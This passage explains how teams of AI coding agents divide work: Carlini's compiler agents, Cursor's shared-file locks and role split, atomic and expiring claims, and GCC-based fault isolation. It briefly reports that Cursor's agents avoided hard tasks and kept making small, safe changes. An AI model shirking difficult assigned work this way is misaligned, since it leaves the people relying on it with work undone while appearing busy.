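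Carlini told the agents to break the problem into small pieces and decide for themselves what to do next. They usually picked the "next most obvious" problem. This habit alone would send identical agents to the same task, but once one agent has claimed it, the second moves on to the next most obvious one. Besides the claiming procedure, Carlini assigned a few agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code and writing documentation.

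The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux operating system, over about 2,000 sessions costing just under $20,000 in total. Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, reviewed the code and compared it to "a competent textbook implementation", Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler*.

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, had more trouble with a similar method. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes agents of equal status that used one shared file to check what others were doing, claim tasks and report progress. A lock was meant to stop two agents from taking the same task. But agents held locks for too long or never released them, and some crashed while holding one. Others changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

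A lock causes this kind of queue whenever agents hold it for a large part of their time. If each agent needs the lock for 5 minutes in every 15, the group can't do more than three agents' worth of work, however many agents it has. Using a separate file for each task, as Carlini did, lets agents claim different tasks without waiting for one another.

Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected any change based on an outdated version. This was simpler and more reliable, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and kept making small, safe changes. The claims prevented agents from taking the same task, but they didn't ensure that anyone took the hard ones. In the ant model, a neglected job becomes more urgent until an ant does it. In an ordinary task list, neglected tasks don't become more urgent unless a developer makes them, for example by raising the priority of old tasks.

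The company solved this by separating the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers completed them without considering the wider project, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of agents then worked on a web browser for nearly a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Fortune (2026) compared the arrangement to a software team. A later version ran thousands of agents for a week, though Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Cursor expected the code to have imperfections.

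Cursor had therefore stopped letting agents choose their roles, although workers still took tasks from a shared pool. An integrator role, meant to check quality and resolve conflicts, created more bottlenecks than it solved, so Cursor removed it and left workers to resolve conflicts themselves. Lin also found that prompts mattered more than the model or the surrounding software, whereas Anthropic's prompts made little difference to its game builders. Both findings could be right, because Cursor refined its prompts over many trials, while Anthropic compared only three.

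### What makes a record useful

Claims have to be atomic, meaning the system accepts or rejects each one in a single step. Suppose an agent takes ten seconds between reading a task list and writing its name on it. If two agents each start at a random moment in the same ten minutes, there is about a 3% chance that both read the list before either has written on it. If a program starts them together, they will almost certainly both see the same task as free and face the two-job game again.

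With atomic claims, the record sets the order. Even if two identical agents try to claim the coding job at the same moment, the system accepts one claim and rejects the other. The agents have now seen different results, so a shared rule can send them to different jobs.

The claims also have to be visible when agents choose. Dochkina's autonomous agents had a record of past roles but couldn't see what the others were currently choosing. Abrahamsson and colleagues' agents could see one another's notes but often didn't look again unless the prompt told them to. Cursor's second method handles this well by rejecting an agent's change if the file has changed since the agent last read it, so the agent has to reread the file before it can claim anything.

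An old claim can be worse than none if the agent that made it has crashed. Suppose A claims the code and then stops working. B finishes the tests and waits forever, and the team scores 0. One remedy is to let claims expire unless the agent renews them. If jobs take half an hour and unrenewed claims expire after an hour, a crash delays a job by at most an hour. If claims expire after 20 minutes, other agents will redo the work of those that forget to renew. Ants avoid stale claims because they respond to the work that remains, regardless of who started it. Coding agents can get the same information from a failing test, which keeps failing until somebody fixes the problem. So it's useful to record both who has claimed a job and whether the job is done.

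Even a perfect record can't help agents divide a task that has no separate parts. Carlini's agents worked well in parallel while there were many failing tests, because each could choose a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was effectively one giant test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler that was known to work. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault involved the randomly chosen files, and the test could narrow it down by recompiling some of them with GCC. This let different agents find and fix different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler compiled two particular files together, so the agents also had to test files in pairs.
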